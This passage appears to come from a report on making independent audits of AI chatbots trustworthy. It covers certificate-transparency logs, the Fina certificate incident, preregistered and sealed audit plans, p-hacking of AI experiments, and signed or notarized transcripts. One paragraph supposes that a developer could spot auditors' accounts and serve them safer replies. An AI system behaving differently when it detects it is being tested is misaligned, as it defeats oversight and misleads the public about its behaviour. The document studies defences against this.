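Failure to log a certificate properly has a more immediate effect, because browsers can block visitors to the site without waiting for an investigation. In December 2025, Ayer found that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most had used logs that were not yet on every browser's approved list, and some had copied the logs' promises incorrectly. Authorities may still issue unlogged certificates, which some customers want for privacy, but these don't work in browsers that require logging.

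### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a service there. Millions of devices use that service to look up website addresses. An attacker with the key to one of the certificates could have impersonated the service, but only to devices that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. Cloudflare found no evidence that this happened. Its timeline shows how long each certificate stayed valid.

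| Certificates | Start of validity | Time until Fina revoked them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | February, October and November 2024; March and July 2025 | About 1 to 33 minutes |
| 4 | September and October 2024 (two in October); June 2025 | 19 to 42 days |
| 3 | May, July and August 2025 | 9 to 102 days, ending on September 4, 2025 |

Both companies said the certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare's timeline does not give the dates of the log entries, but Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, linked to public records of the three certificates still valid in September 2025 and described them as precertificates. Authorities normally log a precertificate before they issue the certificate, so these entries probably appeared on or about the day of issue. If Fina handled the other nine in the same way, the earliest had been public for more than 18 months.

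Nobody acted sooner because Cloudflare, which was best placed to know that the certificates were false, had not noticed them. Its monitor sent alerts to customers, but not about certificates for numerical addresses. The company also had too many genuine certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were too noisy. On September 1, 2025, someone raised the problem on Hacker News, a discussion site. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security flaws and misjudged both. It began to investigate on September 3, after Zhang wrote to a public mailing list hosted by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Fina revoked the last of the certificates within 20 hours of that message.

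Fina's own checks had failed as well, because its internal reviews sampled customers' certificates but, through an oversight, left out test certificates. Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, explained on Fina's behalf that employees had entered the address by mistake during internal tests and that Fina had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare had no way to verify that the keys were destroyed. In the full report, Perincic counted 13 certificates by including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Fina had left that certificate out of its preliminary report, and an outsider pointed it out. Within two days of Zhang's message, other volunteers searching public records found more faulty Fina certificates, including some with spaces in the website's name.

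Android, Apple, Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina by default. Microsoft did, and it blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs. Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Perincic later disclosed that the logs were missing 33 of Fina's valid certificates, which were a special type for payment services.

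Cloudflare has since made its customers' alerts more selective, a change its *Changelog* (2026) dates to August 13, 2026. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, by Yang and Nakarikanti, describes how alerts about routine renewals had made the important ones easy to miss. One customer had stopped reading the alerts, then turned them off. Cloudflare now records a hash of the public key whenever it orders a certificate for a customer, and it sends no alert when a log entry contains a key that matches a recorded hash. The log provides the new certificates, but Cloudflare needs its own record of genuine orders to tell which ones are suspicious.

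### Monitors that missed certificates

Few website owners could read the logs themselves. In 2018, even the smallest set of logs that a reliable monitor needed to follow was growing by about 28 gigabytes a day, according to *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked five public monitors for every valid certificate belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. The best monitor, Censys, missed 12.6%, and the worst, run by Google, missed 52.3%. The researchers had no master list, so they compared each monitor with the pooled results of all five, and the true gaps may have been larger. Results were better for less popular sites, where Censys missed 1% or less.

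A second study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* by Sun, Lin and colleagues, was published in 2024 but used data from early 2020. The researchers queried six monitors for 52 days about roughly 4,000 websites with 964,050 certificates between them. Every monitor failed to return some of the certificates at some point in the trial, from 8.4% for crt.sh to 65.7% for Facebook's monitor. These percentages combine minor and serious faults. The crt.sh monitor was only slow, and nearly all its missing certificates appeared within six days. Facebook's lost certificates when a list of results ran to several pages. Entrust's returned no more than 5,000 results per search, and it took 34 days to show 99% of the new certificates that it found during the trial.

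An attacker could exploit such faults. Entrust's search distinguished capital letters from small ones, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for the normal spelling. Facebook fixed its page error after the researchers reported it. But it then limited each search to 10,000 results and returned the oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com produced only expired certificates. Sun and colleagues proposed "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and compare the answers.

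### Logs that monitors could not keep up with

Even a well-designed monitor can fall behind if a log's operator limits how fast it can read. In April 2025, *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (Stradling, 2025) reported that crt.sh was about 90 million entries behind on one of DigiCert's logs for this reason. Cloudflare's monitor was about 100 million behind, reading 70 entries a second when it needed to read about 120. SSLMate kept up by spreading its requests over four internet addresses. Joe DeBlasio, who works on Chrome, replied in a personal capacity that four of the six operators on Chrome's list ran heavily used logs that fell short of Chrome's 99% uptime requirement.

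Matt Palmer, who had run one of the earliest independent logs, blamed the operators' incentives. Certificate authorities need promises from log operators before they can sell working certificates, so they make sure the logs can accept new entries. They gain nothing when monitors read those entries, so they give reading capacity less attention.

Five organizations (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, according to Ristić's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (2025). All except Cloudflare are also major certificate authorities. Another participant in Stradling's discussion put their combined share of certificates at 91%. Ristić warned that the logs had become a bottleneck, since authorities cannot issue working certificates if too many logs fail at once.

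A newer design, static logs, is cheaper because the operator can compress the data and let other servers store copies for readers. The first such log, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year to run. Let's Encrypt has decided to stop using the old design, and IPng Networks, a small independent company, has started two static logs. agwa.name reported that, by December 2025, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 were static. The official successor to the original standard, Certificate Transparency Version 2.0, never came into use, partly because it was incompatible with existing systems.

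*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft still under development, proposes a more radical change, in which authorities log a certificate before they issue it. Witnesses, which the draft calls cosigners, would then sign the new state of the log. The finished certificate would contain those signatures and an inclusion proof, so a browser would receive evidence of logging instead of a promise. One reason for the change is that signatures designed to resist quantum computers are large. Under one new standard, the three signatures that a website typically sends for a certificate and two log promises would grow from 192 bytes to 7,260. Another reason is that the maximum lifetime of certificates will fall to 47 days by 2029, which will add many more log entries. Cloudflare has announced an experiment with the design in Chrome.

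Evaluators could also log first and publish afterward. A nonprofit can easily wait a day for an inclusion proof before it releases a report, and its readers would then not have to trust a log operator's promise to add the report to the log.

### Whether the same conditions hold for audit findings

Certificate Transparency works best where browsers reject unlogged certificates, but readers are free to believe an unlogged finding about an AI system. Newspapers, journals, courts and regulators could demand a log entry before relying on a finding, but a strict rule would exclude valuable evidence. A parent who finds a disturbing conversation on a child's phone or an employee who leaks a memo will not have logged anything in advance. Applying the rule only to planned tests by organizations would be more reasonable. Research funders could require these tests to be logged, and editors could give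 less weight to unlogged ones. Some tests would still be missing, as with Fina's 33 unlogged certificates, so finding no entries for a product would not mean that nobody had tested it.

Website owners can also recognize a false certificate by comparing it with the certificates they ordered. The same kind of check works well against forged audit findings, because a nonprofit will know that it didn't write a finding filed in its name. A finding's content is harder to check, because only the developer has server records to compare with a transcript, and nobody can look up whether a reply was harmful. Monitors could still notice a report that covered fewer conversations than its plan specified.

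Browser makers have power over certificate authorities because few customers would buy certificates that browsers reject. No organization has similar power over evaluators. A newspaper could keep quoting a nonprofit after a log's operators suspended it, and developers might press the operators to suspend their critics. The Symantec case suggests limiting expulsion to misconduct that the offender's own signed statements can prove. Operators could then suspend an evaluator for signing two contradictory accounts of the same test, but not for using a definition of harm that other people reject.

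Public incident reports would be easier to adopt. No browser maker that took part in the Mozilla discussion had trusted Fina, yet Fina published an explanation there, and volunteers challenged what it had left out. Fina took about two months to answer two of the questions. An evaluator that had made a serious mistake could answer questions in the same way, without anyone deciding whether to expel it.

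### Sigstore and SCITT

Engineers have adapted transparency logs to other kinds of records. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets programmers sign software without guarding a secret key for years. A programmer logs in with an existing account, such as email, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for about ten minutes. The programmer signs the software with that key, and the signing tool records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Users can check that the named account signed the software while the certificate was valid, and the account's owner can watch the log for signatures someone else made in the account's name.

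A small nonprofit could sign its reports this way without managing keys. However, anyone who stole the account's password could sign too. The account name also stays in the log permanently, so testers who fear harassment would do better to sign with an organization's account than with their own.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has developed a more general architecture called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of its components or the results of a test. A transparency service checks the statement against its published registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Registration shows only that the statement met the policy.

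*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft protocol that includes SCITT as an optional layer for records of work that people and AI agents do together. SCITT suits audit findings better than Sigstore does, because one log can accept plans, findings and replies as different kinds of statement, and the registration policy can specify who may file them. Evaluators can also combine the two by using Sigstore's short-lived keys to sign statements for a log built on SCITT's model.

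### A possible log entry

For the nonprofit in the invented case, an entry might look like this:

```
type:            finding
evaluator:       Example Nonprofit
product:         ExampleChat app, teen account, default settings
version shown:   5.1
country:         Ireland
test dates:      March 9-10, 2026
plan:            entry 18204
conversations:   1,000 started; 1,000 recorded
result:          62 replies scored as harmful
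scoring guide:   [hash]
transcripts:     [root of 1,000 salted hashes]
report:          [hash]
funder:          Example Foundation
replaces:        none
signature:       [signature of Example Nonprofit]
```

The product, version, country and dates let the developer check whether the nonprofit tested what it claims to have tested. A difference between the two conversation counts would show that some conversations went unrecorded. The root of the transcript hashes lets the nonprofit later release one conversation and prove it belonged to the original set without releasing the other 999. The developer's reply, a correction or a withdrawal would each be a separate entry pointing to this one.

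An evaluator should not use the descriptive fields for a user's name or for an accusation that a court might order deleted, because the log's operator could not remove either without breaking the record.

An entry like this takes up about a kilobyte. If evaluators filed 100,000 entries a year, the log would grow by about 100 megabytes a year, which is as much as the smallest useful set of certificate logs took in every five minutes in 2018. A journalist could keep a complete copy on a laptop. Monitors would be unlikely to run short of capacity to read the log, as certificate monitors did, but people would still have to read the entries and judge them.

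### Who might run the log and pay for it

University libraries would be reasonable operators because they have experience keeping records for decades and little stake in any particular finding. Evaluators could file each entry in two logs run by different institutions, so that neither institution could block a finding by itself. Developers and campaign groups could serve as witnesses and keep copies, but neither should run the only log. Certificate authorities do run most of the certificate logs, but browser makers supervise them and can remove a log from their lists. A log of findings would lack that supervision unless its main users, such as journals and regulators, agreed to provide it.

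Admission rules can exclude people by accident. Each certificate log accepts certificates only from authorities on its list. Li and colleagues found nine authorities in major root stores that no Google-run log accepted. Chrome then required a promise of inclusion from one of Google's logs, so it rejected every certificate those nine issued. The researchers could not find out why the logs had left out some of them. A list of approved evaluators could similarly shut out a new nonprofit or a freelance journalist. It would be better to admit anyone who can prove control of a name or an account, with a limit on daily entries to discourage spam. The log would then contain some worthless findings, so its operators would need to make clear that an entry is not an endorsement. Readers who wanted only accredited evaluators could filter the results.

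Evaluators would watch for entries in their own names, and developers for entries about their products. Cloudflare's experience suggests that each should make one person responsible for reading the alerts. Journals or universities could run public search services. Others should regularly test these services by comparing their results, as Sun and colleagues recommend for certificates. Comparing reports with plans takes more skill and time, and may not happen unless someone pays for it.

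Computing would probably cost less than the $10,000 a year spent on Tuscolo, which handles far more data than a log of findings would. Most of the budget would go to staff who check identities, answer complaints and help people use the log. Palmer wrote in Stradling's discussion that attempts to raise money for independent certificate logs had never succeeded, so the organizers would need to secure funding before they started. Fees could deter the smallest evaluators. Research funders could instead cover the cost through grants and require the groups they support to use the log. Developers could also contribute, and those who complain about careless outside findings have a reason to want better records. Their money should go through an independent fund with multi-year commitments, so that no company could withdraw support after an embarrassing report. The funding agreement should also guarantee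 a minimum speed at which anyone can read the log, because certificate authorities had little reason to pay for this for certificate logs.

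## Registering the audit plan before testing

If the nonprofit in the invented case timestamps every transcript within minutes and logs all 1,000 conversations, critics can no longer plausibly accuse it of rewriting the evidence. But its report can still mislead if the nonprofit read the replies before deciding what to measure.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Suppose the nonprofit wants to know whether the chatbot gives teen accounts more harmful replies than adult accounts. It compares the two on 20 topics and reports any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the chatbot treats both groups alike, each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 20 independent comparisons, the chances multiply:

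```
no false alarm:            0.95^20  = 0.36
at least one false alarm:  1 - 0.36 = 0.64
```

The nonprofit therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. If it reports only the topic where that difference appeared, readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5%. A reader who knew about all 20 comparisons could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Each comparison would then have to meet a 0.25% threshold, and the overall risk would fall to just under 5%. But timestamped transcripts don't show how many comparisons the nonprofit made.

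In a famous psychology study, Daryl Bem tested five kinds of pictures and reported evidence that people can predict the future, but the effect appeared only for erotic pictures. In *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens asks whether readers believe that Bem expected this pattern before seeing the data. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, and Lakens notes that Bem's result would have failed a threshold corrected for multiple tests.

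An audit that reports a simple percentage has the same weakness. The count of 62 harmful replies depends on the scoring guide. If a strict guide would give 25 and a loose one 110, a nonprofit that chooses its guide after testing can publish any rate from 2.5% to 11% without altering any transcripts.

AI systems make it easy to search through many versions of a test for a desired result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. She ran 2,430 versions of the test, varying choices such as the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust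 result.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means depositing a dated study plan before collecting the data. The plan states the question, the method, the main measure and the analysis, so readers can later compare it with the published paper. Researchers may still report something they didn't plan to look for, but they should label it exploratory so readers know it needs a fresh test. Medicine adopted the practice early. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro.

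A registered report goes further, because a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the process:

1. The authors send a journal their question, any preliminary evidence and the proposed method.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. They can suggest changes while there is still time to make them.
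3. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors carry out the study and write it up.
5. Reviewers check whether the authors did what they had proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

By June 2021, 295 journals offered Registered Reports, mostly in neuroscience and the social sciences. *Nature* has since opened the format to all fields, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. *Nature*'s first completed Registered Report examined how social media algorithms affected users' perceptions during the 2024 US presidential election, a subject similar to that of many outside findings about AI.

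### Whether registered reports give better evidence

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. A plausible explanation is that ordinary journals and authors leave failures unpublished, or that authors adjust their analyses until they get a positive result. But researchers who choose registered reports may also be more careful than their colleagues, or may save them for riskier ideas.

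The Center for Open Science also described a study in which 353 researchers rated the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. Half the comparison papers shared a lead author with a registered report, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals. Registered reports had higher average ratings on every criterion, substantially for the rigor of the methods and slightly for the novelty of the question. The center promotes the format and its staff helped lead the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

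Neither study assigned papers to a format at random. Authors decide whether to submit a registered report, and journals decide which plans to accept, so the two groups of papers may have differed from the start. Tim Errington, a lead author of one of the studies, acknowledged that its conclusions about cause depended on how well the team had matched the papers. Maziarz cites Kaplan and Irvin (2015), who compared clinical trials published before and after registration became mandatory in 2000. Researchers could not opt out of the rule, which removes one source of bias, but other things about trials may have changed over the same years. Randomized evidence may come from the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, where journals are testing a related format in which authors who must collect new data for reviewers first get a plan approved.

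### Undisclosed departures from plans

Registration does little good if researchers depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, either followed their plans or disclosed every change.

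*The Uptake of Preregistration*, a May 2026 study of sports science, similarly found that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles reported hypotheses that were not in their plans. It also cites an analysis of 459 registered psychology studies, 52% of which left out a planned hypothesis and 57% of which added a new one. Reviewers seldom noticed such changes. Among 201 preregistered articles with public review histories, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan.

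A departure from the plan isn't proof of manipulation, since researchers may discover a flaw in the plan that would make the study worse if they followed it. But an undisclosed departure misleads readers, who then credit an improvised analysis as if it had been planned.

### COMPare and the medical journals

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct such reports once somebody pointed out the discrepancies. It checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes (the things a trial measures) as long as they disclose and explain the change.

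The team compared each paper with the plan that existed before the trial began. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes. On average, each paper also contained 5.4 new outcomes that its authors had not declared as new. The team wrote to the journal about every trial with a discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
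|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* posted its letters only as online comments, though it formally corrected one trial.

Editors gave several reasons for resisting. *Annals* editors wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship" and that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. They can, and CONSORT already allows for this by asking authors to declare the change. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, but papers in both journals reported unplanned ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also suggested that interested readers could compare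 the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

Some of the editors' complaints about registries were reasonable. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. The team also made mistakes, but feedback on its published scoring sheets revealed only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

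The journals had public plans, a written standard and, eventually, letters listing each discrepancy, but they still didn't publish most of the letters. A log of audit plans would need someone independent of the publisher to compare each plan with the published findings, and a place outside the publisher's control to post the results. At seven hours each, checking 100 audits a year would take 700 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

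### Preregistration in AI research

AI researchers have begun to register their plans, though some doubt the value. Vaccaro quotes an objection by Horton and colleagues that registration seems to bring little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because they make it easier to try many versions without reporting them. Others argue that publishing the code is enough because anyone can rerun the final test, but the code doesn't reveal the versions that the researcher tried and dropped. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, includes a question about whether the designers registered a public, verifiable plan before building the evaluation.

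For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers registered their scoring criteria in git, a system that programmers use to track changes to files. Their software also checked the model's version after each reply and stopped if it was not the expected one. They described their registration as irreversible, but git's history is a kind of hash chain, so the method is convincing only if someone else has held a copy or a hash since before the test.

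Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used outside timestamps instead. The experiment tested whether two language models would write more similar programs from a psychological theory if the theory was written as explicit instructions rather than ordinary prose. Panossian sealed the plan on August 4, 2026, with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. A number that a US government service published afterward determined the format of each text slot, so Panossian could not choose a convenient arrangement.

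Neither hypothesis met the registered standard, although one of the 20 main tests passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.25%. In an unregistered study, that result might have become the main finding, but Panossian reported it as one result within a failed experiment. The published paper reproduces the sealed plan unaltered, including three statements that later events had made false.

### A plan for the invented audit

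Vaccaro offers a template that covers the model's version, the exact prompts, the settings, the scoring and the history of pilot tests. The nonprofit could base its plan on this template.

| Item | What the nonprofit fixes in advance | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The wording of all 1,000 opening messages and the rules for follow-ups | Keeping only the prompts that worked |
| Model version | The app, the version it displays, and what testers will do if it changes | Reporting only the worst version |
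| Settings | Account age, country, language, memory and every change from the defaults | Searching for the weakest setup |
| Scoring rule | The scoring guide, who applies it, and how they settle disagreements | Loosening the definition of harm |
| Main measure | The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply | Picking a headline from many measures |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 conversations, with no scoring until the last one ends | Testing until the result looks bad enough |
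| Earlier tests | How many prompts and versions the testers tried beforehand | Presenting the end of a search as a first attempt |

Small omissions from the plan can change the result. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 conversations end in an error or a refusal. If the nonprofit leaves them out, its 62 harmful replies are 8.9% of the remaining conversations instead of 6.2% of the total. Either figure could be useful, but the plan should specify which one the nonprofit will report as its main result. If a language model does the scoring, the plan should also give the model's version and instructions.

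The stopping rule matters most when the nonprofit compares two groups. Suppose it checks for a difference after every 200 conversations and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm rises from 5% with one check to about 14% with five.

Auditors also need a way to change their plans, because the app may crash halfway through or the developer may release an update on the second day. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* proposes that researchers register a study in stages and record each departure, with the reason, before they know the results. The nonprofit could file an amendment in the log before scoring begins. Readers would then see that the nonprofit changed its plan before it knew which choice would produce the higher figure.

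### Who reviews the plan

A journal could review the nonprofit's plan as a registered report, but that can add months, and the chatbot may have changed by then. A panel of three or four people could review the plan in a week or two. It might include a statistician, a clinician who works with teenagers, and someone who has built safety filters but no longer works for the developer. Their main task would be to raise objections while the nonprofit can still change the plan. For example, the clinician might point out that few teenagers would phrase a question the way the testers had.

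Reviewers cannot stop a campaign group from burying a dull result in a report it publishes itself. A newspaper could make the kind of promise a journal makes, agreeing in advance to report the result whatever it is, or a funder could make publication a condition of the grant. The group would also have to agree to give a finding of 4 harmful replies the same prominence as a finding of 62.

It could help to ask the developer to comment on the scoring guide, because a developer that accepts the definition of harm before the test will find it harder to reject afterward. The developer shouldn't see the prompts, though, and even a request for comments would tell it that a test is coming.

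### Sealed plans

A public plan gives the developer a chance to block the 1,000 prompts before the test and leave similar ones working. The nonprofit can avoid this by sealing the plan, which means logging a salted hash of it before the test. The entry might look like this:

```
type:         sealed plan
evaluator:    Example Nonprofit
plan:         [salted hash of the complete plan]
reviewers:    [signatures of three reviewers on the same hash]
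open by:      June 30, 2026
signature:    [signature of Example Nonprofit]
```

The reviewers read the plan in confidence and sign its hash, which shows that they saw the same text the nonprofit later publishes. The nonprofit publishes the plan with its report, so anyone can compare the plan with what the nonprofit did.

The entry needs a set date for opening the plan, because otherwise the nonprofit could leave it sealed after a disappointing result. Ordinary registries already have this problem. Collins, in *The preregistration halo*, points out that many preregistrations stay private and that researchers abandon others.

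Even if the plan is sealed, a developer might notice 1,000 similar conversations from a few new accounts and give those accounts safer replies. To avoid this problem, *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for checking that a company is running the model it advertises, has the auditor reveal its identity only after receiving the replies. The nonprofit could also conceal its identity until then by using ordinary accounts and spreading its conversations over time.

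### Sealing several plans and opening one

In November 2007, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the next year's US presidential election. They published an MD5 hash of their prediction and promised to reveal the document after the vote. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007), they explained that they had made twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner. They could do this because MD5 was no longer collision resistant.

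With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly create two plans with the same hash, but an evaluator can still publish many hashes. Suppose the nonprofit publishes hashes of 20 plans, each naming a different topic as its main measure. It runs the test, finds a difference on one topic and reveals the matching plan. The plan is genuine and predates the test, but the chance of a false alarm is back to 64%. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls this overissuing and notes that reviewers and editors can hardly detect it unless they know everything a researcher has registered.

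If Example Nonprofit seals 20 plans and opens only one, timestamps alone don't expose the other 19, because they don't show who requested them. A log that requires a signature on every entry lets anyone list the plans the nonprofit signed and ask about the unopened ones. If the log's rules also require evaluators to open every plan by its stated date, including plans for tests they abandoned, a missed date is evidence of a problem.

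Evaluators also need a way to account for unfinished tests. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, sets a total allowance for false alarms in advance and counts every started audit against it, including those never completed. A nonprofit that plans five tests could allow each a 1% chance of a false alarm, for a total of at most 5%. If it abandons two tests, it cannot reassign their 2% to the other three.

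The log should accept only a hash of a single, complete plan. The root of a Merkle tree can cover 20 plans at once, and an inclusion proof would let the nonprofit reveal one of them without showing the rest. When the nonprofit reveals the plan, readers should be able to compute the published hash from the text and the salt alone. If they need any other hashes, the commitment may cover other plans.

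A nonprofit determined to cheat could file plans under several names. It can claim only plans that carry its own signature, so a front group's plan would be useful only if the front group also published the finding. Funders could require grantees to declare every name they use, and readers could be more cautious about findings from a signer with no history.

### Plans written after the results are known

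The nonprofit might run its test in secret, choose the most striking measure and only then register a plan. Yamada calls this PARKing, short for "preregistering after the results are known", and wrote in 2018 that journals had no way to detect it. Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated eight questionable practices that still work in a preregistered study. Vaccaro proposes that researchers attest that they have not begun collecting data, which makes the consequences of being caught worse but doesn't prevent lying.

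The harm depends on what the nonprofit does next. If it presents the old transcripts as new, the plan is worthless, and a timestamp won't expose the deceit because it can't show that a file is recent. If it runs 1,000 new conversations and applies the plan to them, most chance results will disappear, since a false alarm from the secret test has only a 5% chance of appearing again. But prompts that the nonprofit selected because they produced harmful replies will probably produce them again, so readers still need to know how it found those prompts.

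Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered test on the first suitable model released after the registration date, so that outside researchers can't rehearse on it before registering. They tried 11 setups on two tasks with known answers. In about 73% of cases, a setup that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. They then registered the experiment and repeated it on a new model, Grok 4.20, where six of seven misleading setups no longer produced a false result.

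The nonprofit could similarly commit to running its plan within a week of the chatbot's next major update. If readers could confirm which version produced the transcripts, they would know the transcripts were newer than the plan. But more than a quarter of the misleading setups in the original experiment still worked on the next model. The approach also cannot show how an older version responded to teenagers last spring.

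### Harms that nobody planned to find

Many important findings begin without a plan, as when a parent reads a disturbing conversation on a child's phone. If a chatbot told a teenager how to hide an eating disorder, a genuine transcript is enough to establish that it happened, however many other conversations were harmless. A plan becomes important when someone claims that such replies are common, or more common in one product than another. The nonprofit could treat the parent's transcript as a lead, then register a plan to test how often similar conversations produce harmful replies.

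A test that finds nothing would not prove the parent wrong. If a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000 such conversations, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. A product that handles a million of these conversations a day would still produce that reply about 100 times a day.

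## Proving what the AI system said

Even if the nonprofit in the invented case sealed its plan and timestamped every transcript, the developer can claim that its chatbot never wrote the 62 harmful replies. A hash can only reveal changes made to a transcript after someone calculates it, so the nonprofit also needs evidence that the conversations took place.

### Why screenshots and web sessions prove little

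Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar weaknesses in other common records. Users can edit exported text without leaving a trace, and a shared link opens whatever the company's server holds at the time. Users can also regenerate a reply or reword an earlier question, so a conversation may have several branches. A transcript of one branch can be accurate and still omit earlier attempts.

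Courts already receive records of AI conversations as evidence. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted complete conversations. According to Xing and colleagues, the authenticity of the records in these cases depended on seized devices, later admissions, or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the company's logs. A nonprofit usually can't rely on any of these. Its screenshots and its own log are testimony, so they are only as convincing as the nonprofit.

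Encryption doesn't help, although chatbots use it for every message. Browsers and servers communicate through a protocol called TLS, which works roughly as follows:

1. The server proves its identity with a certificate and a digital signature.
2. The browser and the server agree on secret keys, which both of them hold.
3. Each side encrypts its messages with these keys and attaches a tag calculated from the message and a key. The recipient recalculates the tag to check that nobody changed the message on the way.

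Only the browser and the server have the keys needed to make a tag, so a valid tag convinces the browser that a message came from the server, but it doesn't convince anyone else, because the browser could have made it. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains that the server uses its signature to identify itself, not to sign the messages that follow. A tester who saved an entire session could therefore replace a harmless reply with a harmful one and calculate a valid tag for it.

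### Responses signed by the developer

The developer could solve this by signing each reply with a key that only it holds. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to add such signatures to existing APIs. The user's software requests a signature and can include a random number. The provider hashes the request and the reply, then signs the two hashes together. If the reply arrives in pieces, a hash chain shows whether any are missing or out of order. In a simulation on one computer, checking took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds per response.

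The signature has to cover the request as well as the reply. Otherwise, a tester could ask for a villain's speech in a play and present the result as advice to a teenager. Guan's strictest setting covers the whole request, but looser settings leave out some fields, so readers need to check which setting the tester used.

Readers have to trust whoever signs, but this is less of a problem here than in most uses of signatures because a developer has little reason to forge evidence against itself. Getting the developer to offer signatures at all is harder. Guan cautions that a signed reply does not prove which model weights produced it or that the provider added no hidden instructions.

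Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the server jointly sign a single hash covering the user's whole account, including every branch of every conversation and a marker for each deleted conversation. A tester could then show that an account contained no hidden attempts, but not that the tester had no other accounts. In their prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

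### Notarized web sessions

Testers can also get evidence without the developer's help by bringing in a notary, an outside party whose computer takes part in the encrypted session. TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO both rely on this idea:

1. The tester's computer connects to the chatbot's server and, separately, to the notary.
2. The tester and the notary carry out the TLS handshake together, so neither of them has the complete keys. They use multi-party computation, a way for several parties to calculate a result without showing each other their secrets.
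3. The tester sends a prompt and receives the reply. To the server, this looks like an ordinary connection.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the session. It cannot read the conversation.
5. The tester later reveals all or part of the conversation, and readers check it against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

The tester cannot invent a reply because making a valid tag during the session requires the notary's share of the key.

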